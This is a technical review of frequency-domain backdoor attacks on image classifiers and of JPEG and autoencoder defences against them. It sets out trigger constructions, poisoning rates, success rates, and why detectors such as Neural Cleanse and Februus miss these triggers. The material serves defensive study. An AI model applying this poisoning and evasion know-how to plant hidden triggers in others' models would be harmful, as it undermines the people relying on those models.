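# Autoencoder and JPEG defences against frequency backdoors in image classifiers, and how augmented training defeats them

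## Frequency triggers and the defences that clean the image first

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "melanoma". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into such a network. The classifier works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but when a picture carries a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns a label of the attacker's choice. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) gives the example of a backdoored model that labels a stop sign correctly until someone sticks a Post-it note on it, and then labels it as a 100 km/h speed limit.

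A sticker on an image is a trigger in the spatial domain, meaning a set of pixel values at some place in the picture. Since 2021, several groups have instead built triggers in the frequency domain, which describes the same picture by the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to it. Changing a few of those strengths spreads a faint disturbance over every pixel, and defences that look for a sticker do badly against it. Researchers have therefore tried the cruder remedy of passing every picture through a lossy operation before it reaches the classifier, in the hope of removing the trigger. Two common choices are JPEG compression and reconstruction by an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it into a smaller internal code.

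### How poisoned training data creates a backdoor

The attacker starts with a training set of correctly labelled pictures, adds the trigger to a small share of them and changes their labels to the target label. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the average error over the whole set is low, without distinguishing poisoned examples from clean ones. The poisoned pictures may show dogs, ships and lorries, but they all contain the trigger, so the network can lower its error on all of them by associating the trigger with the target label. Training on the clean examples keeps the network accurate on pictures without the trigger.

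Suppose an attacker poisons 10 of the 1,000 pictures in a training set with ten equal classes. The poisoning rate is 1%. The owner tests the finished model on 200 new pictures without the trigger, and it labels 188 correctly, a clean accuracy of 94%. The attacker then adds the trigger to the 180 test pictures that do not belong to the target class, and the model gives 171 of them the target label. The attack success rate (ASR) is 171 in 180, or 95%. The ASR excludes pictures of the target class because the model would mostly give them that label anyway.

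How much an attacker controls depends on how the poisoned images get into the training set. Under outsourced training, the attacker sees the data and the network's architecture, trains the model and returns it to the victim. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2022) assumes this arrangement. The victim checks only the model's accuracy on a validation set, so a backdoor that doesn't affect clean accuracy will pass. Under dataset-only poisoning, the attacker plants images, for instance in an open repository from which the victim later collects data, and the victim trains the model. The attacker then doesn't control the architecture, the training settings or any preprocessing of the data. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) allows for both situations, since its attacker needs access to part of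 the training data but not to the model's parameters.

### A picture as a sum of waves

Any image is a weighted sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes or checks with its own spacing and direction. The Fourier transform, F, computes the weights, called coefficients, from the pixels, and the inverse transform, F⁻¹, computes the pixels from the coefficients. Each Fourier coefficient has an amplitude, which is the wave's strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. JPEG uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is similar but uses only cosine waves and coefficients that are real numbers.

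Low frequencies are wide waves that carry large flat areas and broad shapes, while high frequencies are narrow waves that carry edges, fine texture and noise. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) averaged the spectra of validation images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and found most of the strength in the low frequencies.

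Classifiers still use the weak high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested models on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, after filtering out most of the spectrum. Models given only the lowest frequencies were more than 30% accurate, although the pictures looked like blobs of colour. Models given only the highest frequencies reached 50%, although a person could see almost nothing in the pictures. A network can evidently learn from patterns that its owner would not notice, and frequency triggers exploit this.

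### Three frequency triggers

FTrojan, the attack of Wang and colleagues, converts a picture from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It alters the colour channels because the eye is less sensitive to small errors in colour than in brightness. It divides them into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, applies the DCT to each block, and adds a fixed amount to two coefficients, one in the middle of the frequency range at position (15, 15) and one at the top at (31, 31). Then it reverses the transforms. Using both frequencies is a compromise, because a high-frequency change is harder to see but a smoothing filter can erase it, while a mid-frequency change survives smoothing but is easier to see.

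The amount added is 30 for CIFAR-10. With the usual DCT normalisation, changing one coefficient of a 32 by 32 block by 30 shifts each pixel value in that channel by at most about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the two changes together shift it by at most about 4. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Wang and colleagues report an average ASR of 98.78% over five datasets and a loss of 0.56 percentage points in clean accuracy. Low-frequency triggers were less effective. On CIFAR-10, a single trigger component at (4, 4) reached an ASR of 70.85%, compared with 99.94% at (28, 28).

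*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) alters low frequencies instead. It was designed for medical images, where an attack may have to work on models that label every pixel and where moving an outline would spoil the attack. The attacker picks one trigger image, say a photograph of an animal, and computes the amplitude and phase of both it and the victim picture. Inside a window of low frequencies, the new amplitude is (1 − α) times the victim picture's amplitude plus α times the trigger image's. The amplitude outside the window does not change, and neither does the phase at any frequency, which keeps shapes in place. In the skin-lesion experiments, α was 0.15 and the window spanned a fifth of the spectrum in each direction. With 10% of the training pictures poisoned, ASR was 99.53%, and clean accuracy was 85.43% against 86.15% for an unpoisoned model.

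Feng and colleagues found that a blend of this kind is not very specific, since other photographs used in place of the chosen trigger image also set off the backdoor 83.05% of the time. They reduced this to 7.21% by adding correctly labelled training pictures that carried such decoy triggers.

Hammoud and Ghanem choose their frequencies with the Fourier heatmap, a tool that Yin and colleagues introduced to study robustness. The heatmap shows a trained model's error rate on a batch of test pictures when a wave of each frequency is added to them. For each frequency position (i, j), one constructs a picture U that contains only that wave, scaled to a norm of 1, adds it to every picture in the batch at a fixed strength and with a random sign, and records the share that the model then gets wrong. The map is usually drawn with the low frequencies in the centre. A high value means that the model's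 output depends heavily on that frequency.

In the maps of Yin and colleagues, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The details differ from model to model: Krishnamachari (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used a measure based on gradients and found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Hammoud and Ghanem's attacker therefore trains a clean copy of the victim's network first, maps it, and selects the k positions with the highest error. The attacker then treats each colour channel x of a picture as follows:

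x′ = F⁻¹( F(x) ⊙ (1 − M) + A )

- F(x) is the spectrum of the channel.
- M is a grid of the same size, with 1 at the k selected positions and 0 everywhere else. In 1 − M the ones and zeros change places.
- ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry, so F(x) ⊙ (1 − M) erases the picture's own content at the k positions and leaves the rest alone.
- A holds the attacker's values at the k positions and 0 elsewhere. Adding it fills the gaps.
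- F⁻¹ turns the altered spectrum back into pixels.

If the picture has a coefficient of 12 at a selected position and A has 40 there, the result is 12 × 0 + 40 = 40. At any other position, a coefficient of 12 stays unchanged, since 12 × 1 + 0 = 12. For ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, the mask covers 100 of the spectrum's 1,024 positions (9.77%).

FTrojan's addition in the frequency domain is equivalent to adding the same pixel pattern to every picture, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can compute this pattern once and superimpose it. Hammoud and Ghanem instead overwrite the picture's content at the selected frequencies, so the planted coefficients stay constant but the change in pixels varies from picture to picture.

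The triggers also differ considerably in how much they change the image. Hammoud and Ghanem compared them on ImageNet by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure that rises as two images become more alike. FIBA scored 18.05, FTrojan 44.87 and their own trigger between 46 and 48, depending on the network. These scores correspond to typical pixel errors of roughly 32, 1.5 and 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. FIBA's change is by far the largest, but it alters the shading and leaves the outlines in place.

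Hammoud and Ghanem's tests suggest that triggers work better when they use the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. With ResNet18 on ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 1%, the most sensitive frequencies gave an ASR of 87.74%, two random selections gave 53.91% and 56.88%, and two selections of the least sensitive frequencies gave 22.58% and 0.31%. The comparison is not conclusive, because the triggers were not equally strong, and one of the "least sensitive" selections reached 92.81% when the poisoning rate rose to 2%. The attacker does not seem to need an exact match to the victim's network. On CIFAR-10, masks that the attacker had computed for three other architectures still gave ASRs of 97 to 99% against ResNet18 at a 1% poisoning rate.

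### The attack without any defence

Later tests of JPEG and autoencoders need a starting point. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training pictures, Hammoud and Ghanem report these figures:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 93.92% | – |
| 0.1% | 50 | 94.00% | 1.54% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 94.14% | 72.31% |
| 0.4% | 200 | 94.20% | 85.05% |
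| 1.0% | 500 | 94.38% | 99.44% |
| 3.0% | 1,500 | 94.31% | 99.79% |

Clean accuracy stays at about 94% throughout, so a victim who checks only accuracy would not notice the backdoor. ASR, however, rises with the number of poisoned pictures. Fifty have almost no effect beyond ordinary error. For comparison, unpoisoned ResNet18 models put 2 to 6% of triggered pictures in the target class in a related test that used triggers built for other networks. A hundred poisoned pictures produce a working backdoor, and five hundred produce an almost perfect one.

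Defences are hard to measure reliably on the steep part of this curve, because small changes to the attack at a rate of 0.2% can change ASR a lot. At that rate, ASR was 37.80% when Hammoud and Ghanem filled A with random values, and 48.13% when they trained one model instead of two. ASR also varied with the network. DenseNet121 reached 95.77% at 0.2%, whereas VGG19, which lacks the skip connections that carry signals past intermediate layers, reached only 0.44% at that rate and 99.39% at 1%. Hammoud and Ghanem give a single figure for each setting and don't report the variation between repeated runs. A fall in ASR from 72% at a rate of 0.2% could therefore come from the defence or from chance in training, while a large fall from 99% at a rate of 1% is much harder to attribute to chance.

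### Why defences that look for a patch miss these triggers

Neural Cleanse inspects the model and needs no pictures containing the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues presented it in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Researchers still run it as a standard check, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026). *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out its steps. For each label, an optimiser searches for the smallest change in pixels that pushes pictures of every other class into that label. A backdoor is a shortcut, so its target label should need an unusually small change. The method adds up the absolute size of each change (the L1 norm), measures how far the smallest total lies from the median in units of the typical deviation, and treats a model as backdoored when this anomaly index exceeds 2.

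The search relies on the trigger being small and fixed. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues likewise criticise existing trigger reconstruction methods in general for looking for static pixel patterns of limited size. A frequency trigger changes every pixel, and no small patch reproduces it, so the target label does not stand out. Feng and colleagues measured an index of 1.26 for FIBA, compared with 2.56 for a plain white square and 0.83 for a clean model. For FTrojan, the index was 1.85 on CIFAR-10 and 1.62 on traffic signs. Hammoud and Ghanem's backdoored ResNet18 also scored below 2.

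The defence misses these attacks at the customary threshold, though some fall fairly close to it. FTrojan scores 1.85, compared with 1.25 for a clean CIFAR-10 model, so the backdoor did shift the index. The measurements also come from the attacks' designers, who had no reason to tune the defence.

Removal based on Grad-CAM fails for a related reason. Grad-CAM uses gradients to mark the regions of a picture that contributed most to the predicted label. The Februus system of Doan and colleagues cuts out the most influential region, assuming that a trigger strong enough to override everything else must lie there, and fills the hole with a generative network. Against stickers and similar objects, it reduced ASR from 100% to near 0%. But a frequency trigger has no single region to cut out. The influential areas in FIBA's pictures resembled those of a clean model, and Hammoud and Ghanem found the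 same in the examples they show.

Wang and colleagues tested Februus against FTrojan. Februus removed large parts of the images, but on CIFAR-10 the attack success rate fell only from 99.55% to 76.73%. Clean accuracy fell from 86.42% to 10.60%, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

### Cleaning every picture

A defender might inspect the images' spectra instead of their pixels and reject the outliers. Wang and colleagues tested three outlier detectors on a dataset in which 5% of the images carried the FTrojan trigger. Of the images the detectors ranked as most anomalous, 5 to 6% were poisoned, hardly better than a random draw. Hammoud and Ghanem also doubt that simple inspection would work, because the attacker can freely choose the values in A.

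The remaining option is to treat all pictures alike. A preprocessing defence replaces f(x) with f(g(x)), where f is the classifier and g is an operation that takes a picture and returns a picture. Februus also has this form, with a g that cuts out and repaints one region. JPEG compression and autoencoders alter the whole picture, and can be applied without knowing where a trigger is or whether there is one.

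Such a g should preserve the correct label f(g(x)) on a clean picture x. On a triggered picture x′, f(g(x′)) should no longer be the target label, and ideally it should be the correct one. Removing the trigger is trivial if clean accuracy doesn't matter, since a g that returned the same grey square for every input would destroy any trigger. An ASR after cleaning therefore means little unless the clean accuracy after cleaning is reported with it.

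A victim who outsources training receives a finished f and can only attach g in front of it. If f was not trained on cleaned pictures, g lowers its accuracy. If the attacker deliberately trained f on them, the backdoor can still work. When the attacker poisons only the dataset, the victim can also apply g to the training pictures and train f on the output. If g removes the trigger at that stage, f cannot learn it.

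In either case, the outcome depends on which frequencies g discards. If g mainly removes fine detail, it should affect FTrojan's component at (31, 31) most and have little effect on the low frequencies that carry FIBA's trigger.

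## What JPEG compression does to a frequency trigger

JPEG loses information mainly by rounding DCT coefficients, more coarsely for high frequencies than for low ones, and sometimes by storing colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Both operations are simple enough that one can calculate their effect on a given trigger before running any classifier.

### From pixels to rounded coefficients and back

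A JPEG encoder usually begins by converting red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. This is a software convention, since the standard, ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1993), leaves the choice of colour space to the application. The conversion loses nothing apart from small rounding errors.

The encoder may then shrink the colour channels. The standard gives each channel a horizontal and a vertical sampling factor. A channel's width is the full width times its horizontal factor, divided by the largest horizontal factor of any channel, and its height is calculated the same way from the vertical factors. In a common setting, brightness has a factor of 2 in both directions and colour has a factor of 1, so the colour channels keep half the width and half the height. A 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 picture then has 16 by 16 colour channels,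 each with one value for every four pixels.

Next, the encoder subtracts 128 from every value, which centres the range on zero, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8. It applies the DCT to each block:

c(u, v) = ¼ K(u) K(v) Σ s(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

Here s(x, y) is the value at column x and row y, and the sum runs over all 64 pixels. K is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 otherwise. The indices u and v run from 0 to 7 and give the horizontal and vertical frequency. The coefficient at (0, 0) is eight times the block's average value, and the one at (7, 7) measures a fine checkerboard whose sign flips from each pixel to the next. The transform conserves energy, meaning that the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. It is also reversible, so no information has been lost yet.

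The loss comes with quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size q, which it takes from a table with one entry per frequency, and rounds the result to the nearest integer. It stores the integers with a lossless code. The decoder multiplies them by q again, reverses the DCT, adds 128, clips anything outside 0 to 255, enlarges the colour channels and converts back to red, green and blue. For a single coefficient c, the round trip gives

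ĉ = q · round(c/q)

The standard leaves the step sizes open. Its annex, ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), offers one table for brightness and one for colour, both derived from experiments on what viewers can see. It warns that the tables may not suit every application, but most software uses them. *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard* reproduces the brightness table, whose first row is 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61, from the lowest horizontal frequency to the highest. The entry for (7, 7) is 99.

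The quality factor is also a convention. According to a comment in *MJPEG quantization tables*, part of the video program FFmpeg, the standard rates its example tables as "good" and the same tables with every quantization step halved as "very good". The free library libjpeg, whose scale many programs have adopted, assigns the unaltered tables to quality 50. It multiplies every step by (200 − 2Q)/100 for a quality Q above 50 and by 50/Q for a quality below 50, then rounds the result to a whole number between 1 and 255. Quality 75 therefore halves the steps, and quality 90 reduces them to a fifth.

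### When a change survives the rounding

Suppose that a block contains nothing at some frequency, so that c = 0, and a trigger adds an amount a there. After the round trip the coefficient is q · round(a/q). The rounding gives 0 whenever a/q lies between −½ and ½, so the change vanishes if

|a| < q/2

A larger change survives, but usually at a different size, because the decoder can only return multiples of q. The table shows what happens to a change of 30 in two brightness coefficients: the highest-frequency one, at (7, 7), and a low-frequency one whose step is 11 at quality 50.

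| Quality | Step at (7, 7) | A change of 30 becomes | Step of the low coefficient | A change of 30 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 255 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| 25 | 198 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 50 | 99 | 0 | 11 | 33 |
| 75 | 50 | 50 | 6 | 30 |
| 90 | 20 | 20 or 40 | 2 | 30 |

At quality 50, a change of 30 in the highest-frequency coefficient is divided by a step of 99, giving 0.30, which rounds to 0. The change first survives at quality 70, where the step is 59 and half of it is just under 30. At quality 90, 30/20 is exactly 1.5, which gives a nonzero result whichever way the software rounds it. The same change in the low-frequency coefficient survives at every quality in the table.

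JPEG can also make a trigger stronger. At quality 75, the change of 30 in the highest coefficient becomes 50 after compression. A defender who chooses a mild setting to protect clean accuracy may therefore make the trigger coarser instead of fainter.

### Coefficients that are not near zero

The condition |a| < q/2 assumes that the picture has almost no content of its own at the trigger's frequency. Otherwise the result depends on where the natural coefficient lies between two rounding boundaries. With a step of 99, the boundaries nearest zero are at −49.5 and 49.5, and a change of 30 has these effects:

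| Natural coefficient | Decoded without the trigger | Decoded with the trigger | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 60 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| −60 | −99 | 0 | 99 |

The change grows to a full step if it pushes the coefficient across a rounding boundary, and disappears otherwise. If the natural coefficients of many blocks are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of size |a|, smaller than the step q, pushes a fraction |a|/q of them across a boundary. Each crossing shifts the decoded value by q, so the average shift is q × |a|/q = |a|, the amount the attacker added.

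In that situation, rounding concentrates the change in some blocks and removes it from the others, without weakening the trigger on average. With a change of 30 and a step of 99, about 30% of the blocks shift by 99 and the rest do not shift. A brightness channel of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 784 blocks, so a network that combines evidence from the whole image might still detect the pattern.

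How often this happens depends on the frequency. Low-frequency coefficients in photographs commonly range over tens or hundreds of units, many times their step size, so even a change well below q/2 gets through in this scattered form. High-frequency coefficients in smooth areas such as sky or skin mostly lie within a few units of zero. A change of 30 reaches the upper boundary at 49.5 only where the picture's own coefficient is at least 19.5, which happens mainly in hair, grass and sharp edges. Rounding therefore removes a faint high-frequency trigger from smooth areas and leaves irregular remnants in textured ones.

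Images that were previously saved as JPEGs are an exception, because their coefficients are already multiples of the old step sizes. If the attacker adds a trigger to such an image and the defender compresses it again with the same table and block grid, every change smaller than q/2 rounds back to the original value, however large the natural coefficient is. Cropping or resizing the image between the two compressions moves the grid and removes the defender's advantage. A second compression at the same setting does almost nothing to a trigger that survived the first, because the surviving coefficients are also multiples of q.

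### Triggers set in larger blocks

When FTrojan attacks CIFAR-10, it adds 30 to two coefficients of a 32 by 32 block. JPEG divides the same area into sixteen 8 by 8 blocks, each containing part of the pattern. A change of 30 has an energy of 30² = 900, and because the DCT conserves energy, each of the sixteen blocks receives an average of 900/16 = 56.25. The square root of 56.25 is 7.5, so a trigger component of 30 in the attacker's transform averages 7.5 per block in JPEG's. That 7.5 is the total for the block and may be split over several neighbouring coefficients.

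This reasoning can be checked against measurements by Wang and colleagues, who also built the trigger in smaller blocks while keeping the amount added to each coefficient at 30. Halving the side of the block fits four times as many blocks in the picture, which quadruples the trigger's energy and should lower the peak signal-to-noise ratio by about 6 decibels. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 40.9 decibels for blocks of 32, 36.1 for blocks of 16 and 30.3 for blocks of 8, so it dropped by 4.8 and then 5.8 decibels. The first drop is probably smaller because rounding pixels to whole numbers also adds a little error, which matters most when the trigger is faint.

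FTrojan's two components differ in how much they vary around the average of 7.5. The component at (15, 15) spreads nearly evenly over the sixteen blocks. It falls close to position (4, 4) in each, since a frequency index in a block of 32 corresponds to about a quarter of that index in a block of 8. The component at (31, 31) is a checkerboard that is strongest in the middle of the large block and fades towards its edges. Its total is about 12 in each of the four central blocks, about 6 in each of the eight blocks along the sides and under 3 in each corner block.

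All of these values are far below 49.5, half the step for the highest frequency at quality 50. At quality 90 that threshold falls to 10. The component at (15, 15) is still below it, while the (31, 31) component is borderline, at just over 10 in the highest coefficient of the central blocks. Comparing FTrojan's 30 directly with JPEG's table would wrongly suggest that the trigger comfortably survives quality 90. For larger pictures the attack adds 50 instead of 30, which raises the average to 12.5.

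An attacker could avoid this dilution by using 8 by 8 blocks aligned with JPEG's, so that the full 30 goes into a single coefficient of every block. This would make the trigger more visible, because it would carry sixteen times the energy.

### Why colour triggers are more exposed

The calculation so far does not account for the fact that FTrojan alters only the colour channels. JPEG compresses these channels more heavily than brightness because errors in colour are hard to see, which is also why FTrojan uses them.

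Part of JPEG's saving on colour comes from the quantisation table. The first row of the colour table is 17, 18, 24, 47, 99, 99, 99, 99. The fifth entry in the brightness table is only 24. At quality 50, a change of 30 at that frequency becomes 24 in the brightness channel but is rounded to zero in a colour channel.

The reduction in colour resolution does more damage, because it happens before any rounding and a high quality factor does not prevent it. Software commonly replaces each 2×2 square of colour values with their average. For a wave at index k of a 32-pixel block, averaging two neighbouring pixels multiplies the wave's amplitude by cos(πk/64). At k = 31 the factor is about 0.05, because the neighbours have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Averaging in both directions leaves about 0.25% of the amplitude, so nearly all of FTrojan's high-frequency component is lost before the encoder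 computes any DCT.

At k = 15 the factor is 0.74, and 0.74 × 0.74 leaves 55% of the component at (15, 15). The colour channel is now only 16 pixels wide, so index 15 is its highest frequency. This puts the trigger's middle frequency where the colour table has a step of 99. The smaller channel also has fewer pixels to contribute to each coefficient. Together these effects reduce the original 30 to about 4 per 8 by 8 block. To survive in a coefficient near zero, the change would have to exceed 10 at quality 90 and 5 at quality 95.

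FTrojan's mid-frequency component helps it survive smoothing filters, but not JPEG compression with reduced colour resolution. This compression should remove both of the trigger's components in smooth areas of the image, even at settings where the compressed picture looks identical to the original.

This estimate is approximate for two reasons. The colour formulas that Wang and colleagues print differ from the ones JPEG software normally uses, so a change of 30 in their channels is somewhat larger or smaller in JPEG's. The reduction in colour resolution is also optional. The example tables assume that colour resolution is halved only horizontally, and some programs keep full colour resolution at high quality settings. Two programs set to quality 90 can therefore treat the same colour trigger quite differently, and readers can't tell which treatment a test used if only the quality factor is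 reported.

### Which triggers should survive

Conservation of energy also lets us estimate a trigger's effect on a block's coefficients from its typical pixel error. An error of r in each of the 64 pixels has a total energy of 64r², so the changes in the coefficients have a root sum of squares of 8r. On ImageNet, the typical error is 32 for FIBA, 1.5 for FTrojan and 1 for Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger, which gives about 256, 12 and 8 per block.

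FIBA's 256 lies mostly in the low frequencies. The first three steps in the brightness table are between 10 and 16 at quality 50 and no more than 80 at quality 10, so FIBA should survive JPEG at almost any setting. The other two triggers have to divide 12 or 8 among several coefficients. In the upper half of the frequency range, most steps at quality 50 are above 50, so a change to a coefficient near zero must exceed 25 or more to survive, and most of what these triggers place there should be lost. Their low-frequency components have a better chance, because the threshold there is only 5 to 8 and natural coefficients vary widely.

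Measurements on other systems show similar effects. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, observe that many invisible triggers depend on faint high-frequency content and stop working when compression removes it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression With Selective Frequency*, attacked neural networks that compress images and found that a strengthened version of FTrojan lost most of its effect at quality 90.

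This arithmetic leaves out the classifier, which may respond to a remnant of the trigger or ignore it. Its response can change abruptly. Wang and colleagues placed the trigger in only some of the 49 large blocks that their method uses in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. On ImageNet, the attack success rate was 15.5% with four blocks and 90.63% with nine. A compression setting that deletes the trigger from most of a picture could therefore leave an attack that mostly fails or one that mostly succeeds. These networks had also been trained on the reduced trigger, so we cannot infer from the figures how a network that learned the complete pattern would react to what JPEG leaves of it. We also cannot predict from the step sizes how many clean pictures the classifier will get wrong once their fine detail has been rounded in the same way.

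## What an autoencoder does to a frequency trigger

An autoencoder consists of two networks in sequence. The encoder turns a picture x into a list of numbers, the code, which is usually much shorter than the list of pixels. The decoder turns the code back into a picture g(x) of the original size. Neither network starts out with a rule about frequencies. The defender collects n clean pictures and trains both networks to minimise

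E = (1/2n) Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all pixels.

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) proposed an autoencoder with this objective as a filter against backdoors. It needs no labels and no access to the classifier's parameters. They argued that training it only on clean pictures makes its code represent the features those pictures share. A new picture of the same kind should then come out almost unchanged, and an unfamiliar one too distorted to set off the backdoor.

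Their triggers were whole pictures unlike the training pictures, showing digits printed in computer fonts. A picture with a frequency trigger resembles the training pictures except for a faint added pattern, and the training objective does not penalise the network for reproducing that pattern. The autoencoder removes it only if the code lacks the capacity to represent it. For a linear autoencoder, one can calculate which patterns the code can represent.

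### The best linear autoencoder

A linear autoencoder computes each number in its code as a weighted sum of pixels, and each output pixel as a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose images had only two pixels, each with a variance of 100, and a covariance of 90 because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The variance is 190 in the direction where both pixels rise together and 10 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A code with only one number reconstructs the pixels most accurately by storing the shared part and dropping the difference.

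If the two pixels lie 12 and 8 above their averages, the autoencoder reconstructs both as 10 above. A trigger that adds 2 to one pixel and subtracts 2 from the other leaves this output unchanged, but one that adds 2 to both pixels raises both outputs to 12 and so passes through at full strength.

Principal component analysis (PCA) extends this to pictures of any size. It finds the pattern along which the training pictures vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Any picture, minus the average picture, is a weighted sum of these components, x = Σ cᵢVᵢ. Leaving out component i adds cᵢ² to the squared error, and the average of cᵢ² over the training set is the component's variance. A code of r numbers can store r components, so storing the r with the largest variance gives the smallest average error. Lieberman, Diffenderfer and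 colleagues (2023), in *Neural Image Compression*, use this classical result to explain how learned image compressors behave.

Because the system is linear, adding a trigger t to any picture changes the output by exactly the part of t that lies in the kept components.

### From components to waves

In photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends mostly on how far apart they are and hardly at all on where they are in the picture. Write C(d) for the covariance at distance d. Along one row of pixels, multiplying a wave of frequency w by the covariance matrix gives

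Σₓ C(x − x′) sin(wx + α) = λ(w) sin(wx′ + α), with λ(w) = Σ_z C(z) cos(wz)

Multiplying the wave by the pixel covariance matrix returns the same wave scaled by λ(w), so the wave is a principal component with variance λ(w). This is exact for images that wrap around at the edges and approximate for others. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*. They also found that the components with the least variance in CIFAR-10 corresponded mainly to high-frequency waves.

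The amplitude of the waves in natural pictures falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so their variance falls roughly as 1/f². Ranking the components by variance therefore ranks them from low frequency to high. A short code keeps the waves inside a circle around the centre of the spectrum and drops the rest. For pictures with K colour channels, Lieberman and colleagues give the condition for keeping a wave with i cycles across the picture and j cycles down it as

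i² + j² ≤ r/(πK)

A grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 positions in its spectrum, and a 256-number code can hold a quarter of them. Those 256 positions fill a circle of radius R = √(256/π) ≈ 9, so the autoencoder keeps waves of up to about 9 cycles per picture, where the maximum along a row or column is 16. It removes a trigger at 12 cycles but leaves one at 4 cycles intact. To remove the trigger at 4 cycles as well, the defender would have to cut the code to about 50 numbers, which would also erase everything in the picture finer than 4 cycles.

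A DCT index of k in a 32-pixel block corresponds to k/2 cycles, so FTrojan's components at (15, 15) and (31, 31) lie about 10.6 and 21.9 cycles diagonally from the centre. This code would drop nearly all of both. FIBA's low-frequency blend falls inside the circle if the code for its larger pictures also has one number for every four pixels. The result for Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger depends on how many of the 100 selected positions lie inside the circle.

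FTrojan is even more vulnerable because it alters only colour. The formula above gives every channel an equal share of the code, but red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together in photographs, so brightness varies far more than colour differences do. If each of two colour channels had a sixteenth of the power of brightness at every frequency, a 256-number code would keep brightness up to about 8.5 cycles and colour only up to about 2. JPEG software also discards fine colour detail when it reduces colour resolution, although programmers chose that reduction.

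### Nonlinear networks, large codes and skip connections

Practical autoencoders have nonlinear layers, and their decoders can produce a sharp edge or a familiar texture from a few numbers. The circle therefore no longer strictly limits them, but they still favour high-variance patterns, at least early in training. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) prove in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that, with a sufficiently flexible encoder, the linear analysis applies to any decoder at the start of training, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. In their experiments, convolutional and fully connected autoencoders learned to reconstruct the high-variance components first and the others far more slowly.

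Squared error explains this order. A wave with a tenth of the amplitude contributes a hundredth of the error, so reproducing it reduces the error very little. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) attributes the neglect of weak frequencies mainly to the gradient of the squared error, which shrinks towards zero as the error does.

Longer training can undo the effect. *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2019) describes fitting a five-layer convolutional autoencoder to one picture at a time, using finely detailed pictures with added low-frequency noise. After 20 steps, the network reproduced the noise but not the detail, and after 500 steps it reproduced both. Stopping early would therefore preserve a low-frequency trigger better than the picture's own texture.

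The preference also depends on the data. *Image quality measurements and denoising using Fourier Ring Correlations* (2022) compares two denoising networks, one trained on ordinary pictures and the other on pictures altered to have equal average power at every frequency. The second network recovered the frequencies much more evenly. Networks of this kind seem to favour strong patterns, which in natural pictures are the low frequencies.

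A larger code weakens the filter. If the code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, a linear autoencoder can copy its input exactly, including the trigger, even if it was trained only on clean pictures. Skip connections from the encoder to the decoder also weaken the filter, because they let the trigger bypass the code and copying the input is the easiest way to reduce the reconstruction error.

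Designers can discourage an autoencoder from copying its input by adding noise to the training pictures and training it to output the clean versions. If the network is linear and its code size is unlimited, the best network multiplies each component by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the component's variance and σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = 25, a component of variance 400 keeps 94% of its amplitude and one of variance 4 keeps 14%. A trigger shrinks by the same factor as the picture's own content at that frequency.

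### What trained autoencoders lose

Ramesh and colleagues trained a nonlinear autoencoder on CIFAR-10 that compressed 3,072 pixel values into a code of 1,600 numbers. The average spectra of the originals and the reconstructions differed most at high frequencies. The linear formula would put the limit for a code of this size at about 13 cycles, so one would expect losses near the edge of the spectrum. They tested only one network, and averages over many pictures don't show how much of a particular faint pattern would survive.

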